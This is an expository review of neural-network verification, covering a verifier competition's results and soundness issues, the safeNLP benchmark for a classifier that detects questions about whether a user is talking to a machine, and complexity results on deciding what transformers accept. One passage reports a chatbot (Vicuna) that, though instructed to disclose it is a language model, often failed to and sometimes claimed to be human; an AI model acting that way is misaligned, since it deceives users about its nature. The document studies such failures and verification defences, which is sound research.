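A verification program can give wrong answers even when its algorithm is sound. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and Vibecheck never did. Agate did so 955 times, which its developer partly blamed on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

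The competition's scoring can also reward unproven answers. SobolBox returns "true" when an extensive search finds no violation, and its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". Such answers raise a tool's score on average if they are right more than 15 times in 16. On ACAS Xu, SobolBox declared 115 properties true this way and lost no points.

Some of the benchmarks show how much work goes into getting E and Φ into a form that the tools accept. In one, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. The proposers joined it to a second network that generates the camera's picture from four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading error and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. The result is a single network with four inputs. Nine tools settled all 60 questions about whether its output stays close to a simple linear formula. A verifier can thus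 replace the simulator search used for the emergency brake, but its answers cover only pictures that the second network can generate. In another benchmark, the property involved sines and cosines from the physics of a power grid. The competition's specification language had no such functions, so the proposers built the equations into the network.

Until a new version in 2026, the language could not express comparisons between two runs of the same network, such as monotonicity, which means that a larger input never gives a smaller output. Five tools tried a new set of 50 monotonicity questions about the ACAS Xu networks. Four found counterexamples for all 50, and the fifth found them for 47.

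### Why parameter count misleads

The largest network in the competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and apply attention to them, had between 68,000 and 76,000, and only two or three layers. The numbers of questions that the two best tools settled do not follow size at all:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input numbers | Questions | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck |
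|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 111 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 158 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 20 | 20 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 16 |

For VGGNet-16, α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 properties in under half a minute each and took about 18 minutes for each of the other three. On the transformers, roughly 2,000 times smaller, it failed to settle 77 of the 200 questions. Transformers made up 6% of the main track's questions but 37% of those the winner failed to settle.

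Multiplying a parameter by a range takes the verifier little more computation than multiplying it by a number. A question is hard when many nonlinear steps are uncertain, and how many are uncertain depends heavily on E. Some VGGNet-16 questions vary a single pixel, which leaves most neurons firmly on one side of zero, while others vary all 150,528 input values. The image generators can have 68 million parameters, but they have only five inputs, which vary only a little in each question.

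Comparing the two success rates also exaggerates the effect of attention, because the questions were chosen differently. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer benchmark, left out every picture that simple bounds could easily handle, while the VGGNet-16 questions were not filtered this way. The CIFAR-100 classifiers make a fairer comparison, because they have the same number of inputs as the transformers, the same 100-second limit and a similar filter against easy cases. Excluding the 33 CIFAR-100 questions for which it found a counterexample, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the remaining 167, or 76%, compared with 62% for the transformers. Attention therefore seems to make verification harder, even though the transformers have only about a fortieth as many parameters.

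One result appears to contradict this. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, in about a second each. This may be a breakthrough, but there are reasons for doubt. The proposers had also removed every picture for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so a program that always answered "true" would probably get full marks. Ladner and colleagues include the proposers' warning that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound tools. ACT proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 properties and gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. Proofs that an independent program could check would settle whether ACT's results are correct.

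Even these small transformers are simplified. Ordinary transformers divide each token's numbers by their spread, which depends on the input, so a verifier must handle division by an uncertain quantity. The proposers replaced this step with one that uses fixed numbers after training. They also trained the networks to resist small changes, and the resulting networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Other networks in the competition have similar limitations. One classifier, trained to be provably robust, gets 85% of its test pictures right, but α,β-CROWN could prove only 60% to be both right and robust. For another 14%, it reached no result within 1,000 seconds.

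A chatbot's network has dozens of attention layers rather than three. In the competition's one text benchmark, verifiers don't have to analyze these layers because they check only a classifier of about 4,000 parameters that takes a language model's embeddings as input. Some researchers instead replace parts of a language model with simpler networks and verify those.

### Rounding and the rule on counterexamples

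Szász and colleagues showed that rounding can invalidate a proof. Rounding can also make a counterexample unreliable, since an input may violate the property in the verifier's arithmetic but not when someone runs the network, or vice versa.

Earlier competitions dealt with this by accepting counterexamples that missed the constraints by no more than a small tolerance. But this changes the property being checked. In the toy network, the property $y \le 0.5$ is true, and the input $x = 0.8$ gives exactly 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.0001, that input would count as a violation. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and the judges would have to accept both answers.

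For 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy its constraints exactly. They ran the input through a fixed version of the standard program ONNX Runtime on a CPU and checked the output. If the output violated the property without any tolerance, the counterexample was correct and any claimed proof of the property was wrong. If the output violated the property only when a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ was allowed, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got full points, but the counterexample could not be used against another tool's proof.

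Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference program also rounds, so an input very close to the boundary could be a counterexample on one machine but not on another. The rule makes the verdict repeatable but does not make the proofs hold on every machine.

A verifier can instead account for rounding by widening every range enough to cover the possible error. PyRAT does this, but its developers guarantee it only for calculations on a CPU, not for the faster ones on a GPU. They entered PyRAT in competition on a machine without a GPU in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, and on one with a GPU in 2026.

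Another approach is to take S to be the program that runs the network, so that a proof applies to the arithmetic the computer actually performs (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*). However, an addition with rounding is no longer a linear equation. If the verifier represents the arithmetic exactly, bit by bit, each of the network's thousands or millions of additions and multiplications becomes a separate small logical formula.

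## Checking that a chatbot recognises a question about being a machine

The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, is motivated by European Union legislation. According to the benchmark's proposers, whose description Ladner and colleagues reproduce, the legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when asked. A developer might want to prove that a chatbot always does so. But people can ask in countless ways, from "Are you a robot?" to "I'm a man, what about you?", and nobody has a formal definition that covers them all.

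A chatbot can be instructed to disclose that it is a machine, but it may not comply. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) instructed Vicuna, an open chatbot with 13 billion parameters, to answer any question about its identity with only "I am a large language model". It did so for 58% of such questions, and in at least five cases it claimed to be human. Vicuna dates from 2023 and current chatbots probably do much better, but a high success rate doesn't prove that a chatbot will always comply.

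Casadio and colleagues therefore put a small classifier in front of the chatbot to detect messages that ask whether the user is talking to a machine. When it detects one, an ordinary program can print a fixed reply without passing the message to the chatbot. That program is easy to verify, so the remaining task is to verify the classifier.

### From questions to boxes

Casadio and colleagues used R-U-A-Robot, a dataset of 6,800 sentences from templates, paid volunteers and existing sources. Of these, 2,720 are labelled as requiring the chatbot to disclose that it is a machine, 3,400 as not requiring it and 680 as unclear. They added the unclear sentences to the first group as a precaution.

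They then generated variants of each question. Some contain a typo, such as "Are you a ronot?". Others have a word missing, repeated or out of order, or a verb in another tense ("Can u tell me if you were a chatbot?"). They also asked Vicuna to rephrase each sentence five times to get freer rewordings.

Sentence-BERT, a transformer with 22 million parameters, turns each sentence into an embedding, which in safeNLP is a list of 30 numbers. It has learned from examples to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. Each question is then a point in 30-dimensional space, and its variants form a cloud around it.

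The box E is the smallest one around the cloud, running from the lowest to the highest value of each of the 30 numbers. The classifier S has 128 ReLU neurons, two output scores and 4,226 parameters. The property Φ is that the score for "asks about being a machine" is higher than the other score everywhere in E. Verifiers can handle all three as they handle the aircraft networks.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the encoder places "Are you a robot?" at (1, 1), "Are you a chatbot?" at (2, 3) and "Am I talking to a machine?" at (4, 4). The smallest box containing all three runs from 1 to 4 in both dimensions. The classifier recognises the question wherever $y - x > -2$. It gets all three sentences right, because $y - x$ is 0, 1 and 0. But at the corner (4, 1) the difference is −3, so a verifier refutes the property with a counterexample far from all three sentences.

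Casadio and colleagues reduce this problem by rotating the axes to line up with the cloud. In the example, the new axes can be $u = x + y$ and $v = y - x$. The three points have $u$ between 2 and 8 and $v$ between 0 and 1. The proof succeeds because $v$ is never negative in the new box. The box's area also falls from 9 to 3. The triangle between the points has an area of only 1.5, but computing its equivalent in many dimensions takes too long.

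### What the verifiers settled

The benchmark has 1,080 boxes, some from R-U-A-Robot and some from a similar collection of medical questions, with a limit of 20 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled every box, and PyRAT settled all but 33. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, gave 86 wrong or unsupported answers even though the network is small.

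The two best tools proved 418 of the properties and refuted 662. The classifier therefore gives the wrong label somewhere in 61% of the boxes, even though its developers had trained it specifically to avoid such errors.

It is hard to know how much that matters, because each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers and nobody has a general way to turn such a list back into a sentence. It may be like the corner (4, 1), which corresponds to nothing a person could type. A box in 30 dimensions has $2^{30}$ corners, or about a billion, but in their main case study Casadio and colleagues determined each box from only 17 sentences, the original question and 16 generated variants.

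The 418 proofs are also hard to interpret. Each shows that the classifier will recognise any sentence whose embedding lies in the box. To conclude that the filter recognises every rewording of the question, one would also have to prove that Sentence-BERT puts every rewording in the box. Nobody has proved this, and Sentence-BERT has about 5,000 times as many parameters as the classifier. Including Sentence-BERT in S would bring back attention, and *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a paper on filters for language models, describes the resulting bounds for text as too loose to be informative.

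Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between regions of numbers and the meanings of sentences. In the toy example, "Do you like talking to machines?" might be at (3, 3.2), inside even the triangle, although the user is not asking what the chatbot is. "Is there a person at the other end?" might be at (5, 2), outside the box, where the classifier misses it. The proof would still be correct in both cases.

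### How large the gap is

To find out how many rewordings the regions contain, Casadio and colleagues generated 144,500 variants of the training questions, using the rules for typing errors and word changes. They compared boxes around variants with cubes of a fixed size around each question, which resemble the regions that researchers use for images. These are the results for a classifier without special training and the verifier ERAN:

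| Regions | Volume of each | Regions proved | Variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box around all the questions, trimmed | $8 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0% | 51% |
| Cubes with sides of 0.1 | $10^{-30}$ | 0% | 38% |
| Cubes with sides of 0.01 | $10^{-60}$ | 89% | 2% |
| Boxes around word-level variants | $1.3 \times 10^{-30}$ | 2% | 48% |

ERAN proves many of the smallest cubes, but they contain only 2,821 variants, fewer than one per cube. Making the sides ten times longer multiplies the volume by $10^{30}$ and brings in many more sentences, but then ERAN proves nothing. The boxes around word-level variants do better than cubes of about the same volume, both in what ERAN can prove and in how many sentences they contain, so the shape matters as well as the size.

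Marabou, a complete verifier, raised the share of proved word-level boxes from 2% to 12%. The researchers raised the share to 45% by repeatedly searching each box for a point that the classifier handled badly and training the classifier on that point. Adding the variants themselves to the training data had almost no effect.

The 48% in the last row still overstates how well the method works, because it counts variants in all the boxes, including boxes the verifier could not prove. If the variants fell evenly across the boxes, only about a fifth would be in a proved box, even after the better training. The test variants also come from the same kinds of rules as those that define the boxes, so the figure does not show how well the boxes would cover questions nobody had thought of.

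The variants are another source of error, because a rewording may not keep the original meaning. Vicuna turned "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" A box around both sentences requires the classifier to flag the second, even though it has nothing to do with machines. In the medical collection, one of Vicuna's versions begins "I seem to have misplaced my period," where the original asks where the person's period went.

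Two people checked 290 variants against their originals. For Vicuna's rewordings of the R-U-A-Robot sentences, one judged that the label had become wrong in 20% of cases and the other in 24%. For the typing errors and word changes in the same collection, the figures were 1% and 5%. However, the two often disagreed about which variants had the wrong label, with an agreement of 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

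### Remedies and their limits

To filter out variants that change the original's meaning, Casadio and colleagues discard any whose embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less with the original's. The filter removed a third of Vicuna's rewordings of the robot questions when it used Sentence-BERT, but only 18% when it used an encoder with 2.7 billion parameters. The choice of encoder therefore affects which sentences count as having the same meaning, and the filter relies on the same encoder whose reliability is in doubt.

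Another remedy is to shrink a box until it contains no sentence known to have the other label. Casadio and colleagues also propose a measure called embedding error, the share of boxes that contain at least one such sentence, and urge researchers to report it beside the share of boxes proved. Both are sensible, but they account only for sentences that somebody has collected and labelled, so a box may still contain other sentences that should have the other label.

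Results can also be misleading for a simpler reason. Every property in safeNLP requires the same label, so a classifier that flagged every message would satisfy all 1,080 properties but be useless.

Training on the boxes pushes real classifiers some way towards flagging everything. It raised the share of robot questions the classifier recognised from 91% to 99%, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 96% to 85%. With the largest encoder, the classifier recognised 99.8% of the questions, but only 60% of its alarms were correct. About half the sentences are robot questions, so if it flagged everything, about 50% of its alarms would be correct. A proof that the classifier never misses a question is therefore worth little without a limit on false alarms.

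### Lists of sentences instead of boxes

Defining E as a list of actual sentences avoids points that match no sentence. *S-GBT* (2026) describes a common way to do this. For each word, a program looks up the words with the nearest embeddings and treats them as synonyms. The property to verify is that the label stays the same for every combination of replacements. If each word has eight synonyms, a sentence of ten words has $9^{10}$ versions, or about 3.5 billion, and one of twenty words has about $10^{19}$. These are too many to check one by one, so the verifier still needs ranges of values, but the ranges only have to cover sentences that someone could type.

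The list is still based on a guess about which replacements preserve meaning. Casadio and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another. Replacing one word at a time also can't turn "Are you a robot?" into "Am I speaking with a person?", because the questions have different numbers of words.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a stricter version with two short lists for each text. One contains edits that should keep the meaning, such as correcting a typing error, and the other contains edits that should change it, such as adding "not". The program embeds every edited text and computes

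$$\Delta^2 = \min_{x' \in \text{changing}} \lVert E(x') - E(x) \rVert^2 \; - \max_{x' \in \text{keeping}} \lVert E(x') - E(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $E(x)$ is the embedding of the text $x$. If the nearest edit that changes the meaning has a squared distance of 0.5 and the farthest edit that keeps it has 0.2, the gap is 0.3. A positive gap means that the encoder separates the two lists. A negative one exposes a failure of the encoder.

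This check includes the encoder because the program runs the encoder on every text in the lists, but the result applies only to those texts. According to the paper, this kind of stability "is not a semantic property of the encoder". The people who wrote the lists decided which edits keep the meaning.

### Why "harmless" has no formula

Developers would like to guarantee much broader properties than recognising one question, such as that a chatbot is harmless, honest or always on topic. None of these has an agreed formal definition, and the text alone is often not enough to judge whether they hold. A locksmith's apprentice and a burglar can use identical words to ask how to pick a lock. A question to a cooking assistant about red wine is on topic if the wine is for a stew, but less clearly so if the person wants to drink it with painkillers.

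"Honest" has at least two meanings. If it means that every statement is true, the definition needs a formal account of all the facts the chatbot might discuss. If it means that the chatbot does not contradict what it "believes", the black-box problem applies again. A chatbot that repeats a mistake from its training data is dishonest under the first definition but may be honest under the second.

Developers usually rely on labelled examples instead, as they do for pictures of pedestrians. But a program could look up the 6,800 labelled sentences in a table and return "no" for everything else. It would agree with every label but fail to recognise the question when someone asked it in new words. Seshia and colleagues warn that the difference between data and a specification matters especially when the data are scarce, biased or from non-experts. Labels also reflect judgement calls. The 680 unclear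 sentences, for example, call for disclosure in safeNLP only because its developers chose to be cautious.

Seshia and colleagues suggest allowing properties that can hold to a degree. A specification can assign a score instead of a yes or no, such as distance minus the safety margin in the search for braking failures. It can also rank requirements, so that disclosing that the chatbot is a machine takes priority over keeping the answer short. The gap $\Delta^2$ is one such score for text. Scores help when several aims conflict, but somebody still has to define what the score measures. Researchers can use a fixed program to rate how harmful an answer is. This makes the property exact, but it reflects harm only as accurately as the program's ratings do.

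Their other suggestion is specification mining, in which an algorithm infers the property from data. For many components, they argue, the result need not be exact or readable by people. The boxes in safeNLP come close to this, since software derives their limits from examples. The risk is that a bad rewording stretches a box, and the mistake is then hard to find among 60 limits on numbers that have no plain meaning. Specifications of ordinary code contain mistakes too, but a programmer can at least read them. Casadio and colleagues consider a wrong specification more likely here than in many other areas of verification.

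### When a narrow property is worth proving

An imperfect property can still be useful if its errors have mild consequences. In the disclosure filter, a box that contains a sentence with another meaning may make the chatbot announce that it is a machine when nobody asked, which is a nuisance but breaks no law. Casadio and colleagues therefore verify only the label that triggers the filter. Verifying a box of supposedly safe messages would be dangerous, because the proof would guarantee that the classifier labels any harmful message inside the box as safe and lets it through.

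Some narrow properties can also be stated without reference to meaning. In 2020, Johannes Welbl and colleagues verified that a model does not become more confident when words are deleted from its input. Deleting a word is an exact operation, so stating this property does not require a definition of a paraphrase. A model that violates the property is probably not using part of the text, though satisfying it does not make the model's answers right.

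For small changes, a developer may not need boxes. A question with 40 letters has $40 \times 25 = 1{,}000$ versions with one wrong letter. A computer can run the encoder and the classifier on all of them, and if every version passes, this proves the property for the whole filter as computed on that machine. Two wrong letters add 487,500 versions and three add another 154 million, which is still feasible. The result applies only to that question and those typing errors, but it covers only inputs that somebody could type.

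## Transformers that accept text of any length

A computer can run a filter on all 1,000 misspellings of a question. If a text can have any length, there are infinitely many texts to check, so a verifier has to reason about the transformer itself. Theorists have worked out how hard this is for the simplest property they could find.

Research on this topic treats a transformer as an acceptor, which reads a text and returns yes or no. A language model becomes an acceptor if we count its answer as yes whenever its most probable next token is, say, "Sure". The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a given transformer accepts any text at all. Many papers call it the emptiness problem, because the set of accepted texts may be empty. All three inputs to verification are exact here. The system S is the transformer with its weights, the environment E is the set of all texts over a fixed vocabulary,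 and the property Φ is "S accepts no text". None of them depends on a concept that is hard to define, such as "pedestrian" or "paraphrase", so any remaining difficulty comes from the transformer.

### Reducing a safety property to satisfiability

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows how to check a more useful property by checking whether a transformer accepts any input. Suppose a transformer checks settings files and should accept a file only if a value comes right after every key, as in "port 80". One can build a second transformer that accepts a file exactly when the first one does and some key in the file has no value right after it. If the second transformer accepts nothing, the first has the property, and any file the second accepts is a counterexample.

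The same trick works for some questions about explanations. To check that a set of suspicious words always makes a spam filter reject a message, one asks whether the filter accepts any message that contains all of them.

Satisfiability is also a special case of broader verification problems. A verifier that could decide arbitrary properties of transformers could also decide whether a transformer accepts no input at all, so if satisfiability is undecidable, the general problem is too.

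### Tilings written as text

Sälzer and colleagues proved that satisfiability is undecidable for an idealised class of encoders, which are transformers whose tokens can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. These encoders compute with exact numbers. Each token's embedding includes its position $i$ and the running total $0 + 1 + \dots + i$. The encoders use "hard" attention, in which a token receives the plain average of only the tokens with the highest score, whereas ordinary attention gives every token some weight.

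The proof again uses tiles with coloured edges, now laid in a triangle with one tile in row 0, two in row 1, and so on. The problem is whether a given catalogue of tiles can fill a triangle of some size, with matching edges and specified tiles in the first and last corners. No algorithm can decide this for every catalogue, because tiles can simulate a computer. Each row records the contents of the computer's memory at one moment, the matching edges ensure that the next row records the correct next moment, and the last tile fits only if the program stops. An algorithm for the tiling problem would therefore also determine whether any given program stops, and no algorithm can do that for every program.

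A finished floor can be written as a text, row by row, with one token per tile. Counting tokens from 0, row 2 holds tokens 3 to 5 and row 3 holds tokens 6 to 9. For each catalogue, Sälzer and colleagues construct a four-layer transformer that accepts a text exactly when the text describes a correct floor. The first two layers use the running totals to compute each token's row and column. Row 3, for example, starts at token 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The third layer compares each tile with the next tile in its row and with the tile in the same column of the next row. For a tile in row $r$, the tile in the next row is $r + 1$ tokens later, so token 4, in row 2, attends to token 7. The last layer gathers the results, and the transformer accepts if every check succeeded.

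An algorithm that decided satisfiability for all these transformers would also decide the tiling problem, which no algorithm can do. Satisfiability remains undecidable even if the transformers round their numbers, as long as the number of digits can grow with the logarithm of the text's length. The numbers in the construction never exceed a fixed power of that length, so this many digits can store them exactly.

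### Limits on length and precision

Satisfiability becomes decidable once texts have a maximum length $n$, because a computer can then try every text up to that length. Sälzer and colleagues proved that the bounded problem for their encoders is NP-complete if $n$ is written in tally marks and NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in ordinary digits. The work for any particular $n$ is the same, but complexity theory measures it against the length of the question, which includes $n$. A limit of a million takes a million symbols in tally marks, so an accepted text is no longer than the question. In digits the limit takes only seven symbols, so an accepted text can be far longer than the question.

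*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) lists the same pattern for ordinary programs. Deciding whether a program accepts some input within $T$ steps is NP-complete if $T$ is written in tally marks and NEXPTIME-complete if $T$ is written in digits. The problem is undecidable if there is no limit on the number of steps.

Fixed precision also makes satisfiability decidable. Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, such as 16, however long the text is, so attention can distinguish only a limited number of situations. Sälzer and colleagues show that every accepted text beyond a certain length contains a passage that can be removed so that the transformer still accepts the text. A search therefore only has to cover texts up to that length. But the length is exponential in the size of the transformer, and they prove that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard if the embeddings can encode positions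 in any way, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it in that case.

The undecidability and hardness proofs all use hard attention, and Sälzer and colleagues left open whether they carry over to softmax, the function real models use.

### A four-bit counter

*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2026) studies a transformer with even simpler attention. Each token attends only to the token with the highest score, and a fixed rule breaks ties in favour of the earliest or the latest. The embeddings contain no positions, so the model gets information about order only from layers that restrict attention to earlier tokens or to later ones. The paper proves that emptiness is EXPSPACE-complete for this "unique-hard-attention" model.

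One of their examples is a transformer that accepts only texts like this one:

`0000a#0001b#0010c#0011b# … 1111b#`

The binary numbers must count from 0 to 15. A letter follows each number, and each pair of consecutive letters must be ab, ba, bc or cb.

The first layers copy the four digits of each block to the hash sign at its end. Each hash sign then attends to the previous hash sign, which brings two consecutive numbers together at one position. Adding one to a binary number changes one digit from 0 to 1, changes every digit to its right from 1 to 0, and leaves the digits to its left unchanged. For example, 0111 becomes 1000. A small ReLU network can test this rule on the eight digits. Similarly, each letter attends to the previous letter, and the network tests whether the pair is allowed. The transformer also checks that the first number is 0000 and the last is 1111, and rejects the text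 if any check has failed.

Every accepted text has 96 symbols, in 16 blocks of six. There are 512 such texts, because b must fill either the odd or the even places, and each of the other eight places can hold a or c. If the only permitted pairs were ab and bc, the longest possible sequence would be a, b, c, and the transformer would accept nothing.

With $N$ digits instead of four, an accepted text has $(N+2) \times 2^N$ symbols. Each extra digit makes the transformer slightly larger and the text about twice as long.

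### From one row to a corridor

Bergsträßer and colleagues then replace the letters with tiles. When the counter reaches its last value it starts again at zero, and each full count makes one row of a floor. The tile to the left of a given tile is in the preceding block, so the network can compare the two as it compared letters. To compare a tile with its neighbour in the previous row, attention has to pick out the same column there. The two blocks carry the same number, so the score can simply count matching digits:

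$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big( b_k b'_k + (1 - b_k)(1 - b'_k) \big)$$

Here $b_k$ and $b'_k$ are the $k$-th digits of the two blocks, and each term is 1 if the digits match and 0 otherwise. Only blocks in the same column reach the top score of $N$. The tie-breaking rule picks the latest of them, which is in the previous row.

With 30 digits, a row has about a billion tiles, and the floor can have any number of rows. This is essentially the EXPSPACE-complete corridor problem from the account of complexity classes, so emptiness is at least that hard. Exponential memory is also enough to decide emptiness. Bergsträßer and colleagues translate any transformer of this kind into a formula in linear temporal logic, a language for describing the order of events. The formula can be exponentially longer than the transformer, but a known algorithm decides whether any text satisfies it, using memory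 polynomial in the formula's length.

The corridor may have to be far longer than it is wide. Bergsträßer and colleagues choose tiles that imitate a machine counting from all zeros to all ones in a memory of $2^n$ binary digits. Counting this way takes at least $2^{2^n}$ rows. For $n = 4$, the machine counts through 65,536 values and each row takes at least 96 symbols, so the shortest accepted text has at least 6.29 million symbols. For $n = 10$, there are at least $2^{1024}$ rows, which is more than $10^{308}$, although the transformer's size grows only as a fixed power of $n$.

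### Why a compact description makes analysis hard

Emptiness is easy to check for a finite automaton by following the arrows from the starting state to see whether they reach an accepting state. This takes little time relative to the size of the automaton. But the shortest text that an automaton accepts is never longer than its number of states, so an automaton that accepted the same texts as the transformer for $n = 10$ would need more than $10^{308}$ states.

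Bergsträßer and colleagues call a formalism succinct if it can describe sets of texts compactly. They prove that their transformers can be doubly exponentially more succinct than finite automata and exponentially more succinct than recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a memory of fixed size. The easy method for automata then doesn't help, because writing down an equivalent automaton may take doubly exponential space.

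*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes a related difficulty for the kind of transformer used in chatbots. It reduces such transformers to automata whose arrows carry numbers, using a table with a row for each possible beginning of a text and a column for each possible ending. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of just two tokens each, the table has about $6 \times 10^{18}$ entries. The paper gives the table's size as part of the reason it includes no test on a real model.

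Equivalence (whether two transformers accept the same texts) is also EXPSPACE-complete. A developer who has compressed a model might want to check equivalence to prove that the smaller version gives the same verdicts. The problem is at least as hard as emptiness, because testing a transformer for emptiness amounts to comparing it with one that rejects every text.

A small design change can make the problem easier. If every layer attends only to earlier tokens and breaks ties in favour of the earliest, emptiness is in NEXPTIME. The corridor construction no longer works as it stands, because attention would select the matching column in the first row instead of the previous row.

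### Softmax attention

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proved that emptiness, the question of whether a transformer rejects every text, is undecidable for softmax transformers too. This holds even for transformers with two attention layers and no information about token order. Such a transformer can only use how often each token occurs, but it can multiply these counts.

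Take a text with two a's, three b's, six c's and an end marker, which makes twelve tokens. If all attention scores are equal, softmax gives every token the same weight, so attention computes plain averages. Assign 1 to each a and 0 to everything else, and the average is 2/12, or 1/6. A ReLU step then keeps this 1/6 at the b's and puts 0 everywhere else, and the next attention layer averages again:

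$$\frac{3 \times \tfrac{1}{6}}{12} = \frac{1}{24}$$

Doing the same with the c's and the single end marker gives 6/12 and then $\tfrac{1}{2} / 12$, which is also 1/24. The two results agree because 2 × 3 = 6. A transformer that accepts a text exactly when the two results agree therefore accepts only texts where the number of a's times the number of b's equals the number of c's, and it accepts all of them.

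Repeating such steps turns any polynomial equation into a transformer that accepts a text only if its token counts solve the equation. No algorithm can determine for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers, which is the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem. Two layers are enough because any such equation can be rewritten as a system of equations that multiply at most two counts at a time.

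*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same problem to prove undecidability for C-RASP, a small programming language in which programs can move information between tokens only by counting how many tokens so far satisfy a condition. C-RASP programs accept exactly the same sets of texts as a certain class of softmax transformers.

The assumptions behind these results differ in several ways:

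| Work | Attention | Information about order | Precision | Does it accept any text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sälzer and colleagues | hard, averages ties | position and running total | exact or logarithmic | undecidable |
| Sälzer and colleagues | hard or softmax | any encoding of positions | fixed | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Bergsträßer and colleagues | hard, one token | earlier or later | exact or fixed | EXPSPACE-complete |
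| *The Counting Power of Transformers* | softmax | none | exact or logarithmic | undecidable |
| Yang and colleagues | softmax | earlier tokens only | logarithmic inside attention, fixed elsewhere | undecidable |
| Yang and colleagues | softmax | earlier tokens only | fixed | decidable |

Numerical precision seems to matter more than the type of attention. In every undecidable case, attention computes averages over the whole text and the numbers can gain digits as the text grows, so the transformer can count without limit. Fixed precision removes this ability. Exact numbers do not cause undecidability in the model Bergsträßer and colleagues study, because its attention copies a single token's numbers instead of averaging.

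Real computers use fixed precision, and Yang and colleagues give a milder bound for fixed-precision softmax transformers. If such a transformer accepts at least one text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the transformer's size, not doubly exponential. Bergsträßer and colleagues say that their conclusions hold for fixed-precision arithmetic, but they are referring to their own hard-attention model, which can express more than fixed-precision softmax can. They leave open how succinct the softmax version is. The EXPSPACE result is therefore not a theorem about the models that people run.

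The shortest text that a transformer accepts can be exponentially long in its precision. Yang and colleagues point out that a one-layer transformer with $p$ bits of precision can accept exactly the texts that contain at least $2^p$ a's. For $p = 20$, the shortest such text has over a million tokens, so testing only shorter texts would not find any that the transformer accepts.

Their undecidability result also limits testing. In general, no algorithm can use the size of a C-RASP program to compute a length up to which checking every text is enough to trust the program on longer ones.

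### Chain of thought

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain of thought. This text serves as a memory that can keep growing. *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers with chain of thought can carry out any computation that a computer can. Earlier proofs required hard attention.

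Jiang and colleagues prove that a transformer can imitate a counter machine, a simple computer whose memory is a few whole numbers that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. The transformer can keep track of these numbers by counting tokens. The proof assumes that the transformer can write without limit, that attention scores grow with the logarithm of the text's length, and that the network can use perfectly sharp thresholds. For arbitrary input texts, the transformer also needs information about the relative positions of tokens. Without this, the C-RASP programs in the proof cannot even recognise palindromes.

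Verification can then be undecidable even if E contains only one prompt, because deciding whether the model ever answers yes to that prompt can require deciding whether an arbitrary program stops. Setting a maximum answer length removes this problem. If the surrounding program always takes the most probable token, one can run the model on the prompt and read the answer.

### What the theorems mean for real models

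Real models also have a limit on how much text they can read, such as a million tokens. Emptiness is then decidable by checking every possible input, but this search is even less feasible than the one for 20-token prompts.

The limit rules out the longest witnesses. If each symbol is one token, the text for a 15-digit counter has 557,056 tokens and fits, while the text for a 16-digit counter has 1,179,648 and does not. A transformer built to check the 16-digit counter would therefore accept nothing within the limit. With the doubly exponential corridor, the text already exceeds the limit at $n = 4$. The proof of EXPSPACE-hardness depends on texts this long, so it is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify a model with a fixed limit.

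Checking whether a transformer accepts any text can be NP-hard even when the texts are short. Suppose a text consists of 300 tokens, each "true" or "false", and a transformer accepts it if these values make a given logical formula true. To find out whether the transformer accepts any such text, a verifier must determine whether the formula can be made true. Verifiers can still answer such questions at moderate sizes, as some did in the competition.

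A stronger reason to doubt that these proofs are relevant is that they use weights chosen by hand, whereas developers obtain theirs by training. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories of what transformers can do with experiments on 19 tasks. The theories were much more accurate when they predicted that a task is hard than when they predicted that it is easy, because training may not find a solution that can be constructed by hand. For example, three of the theories classify it as easy to tell whether a text contains an even number of ones, but the transformers in the experiments could not learn this even on their training examples. They also failed to learn binary addition, which makes it less likely that training would produce a large binary counter by accident, although checking a counter is a different task from adding.

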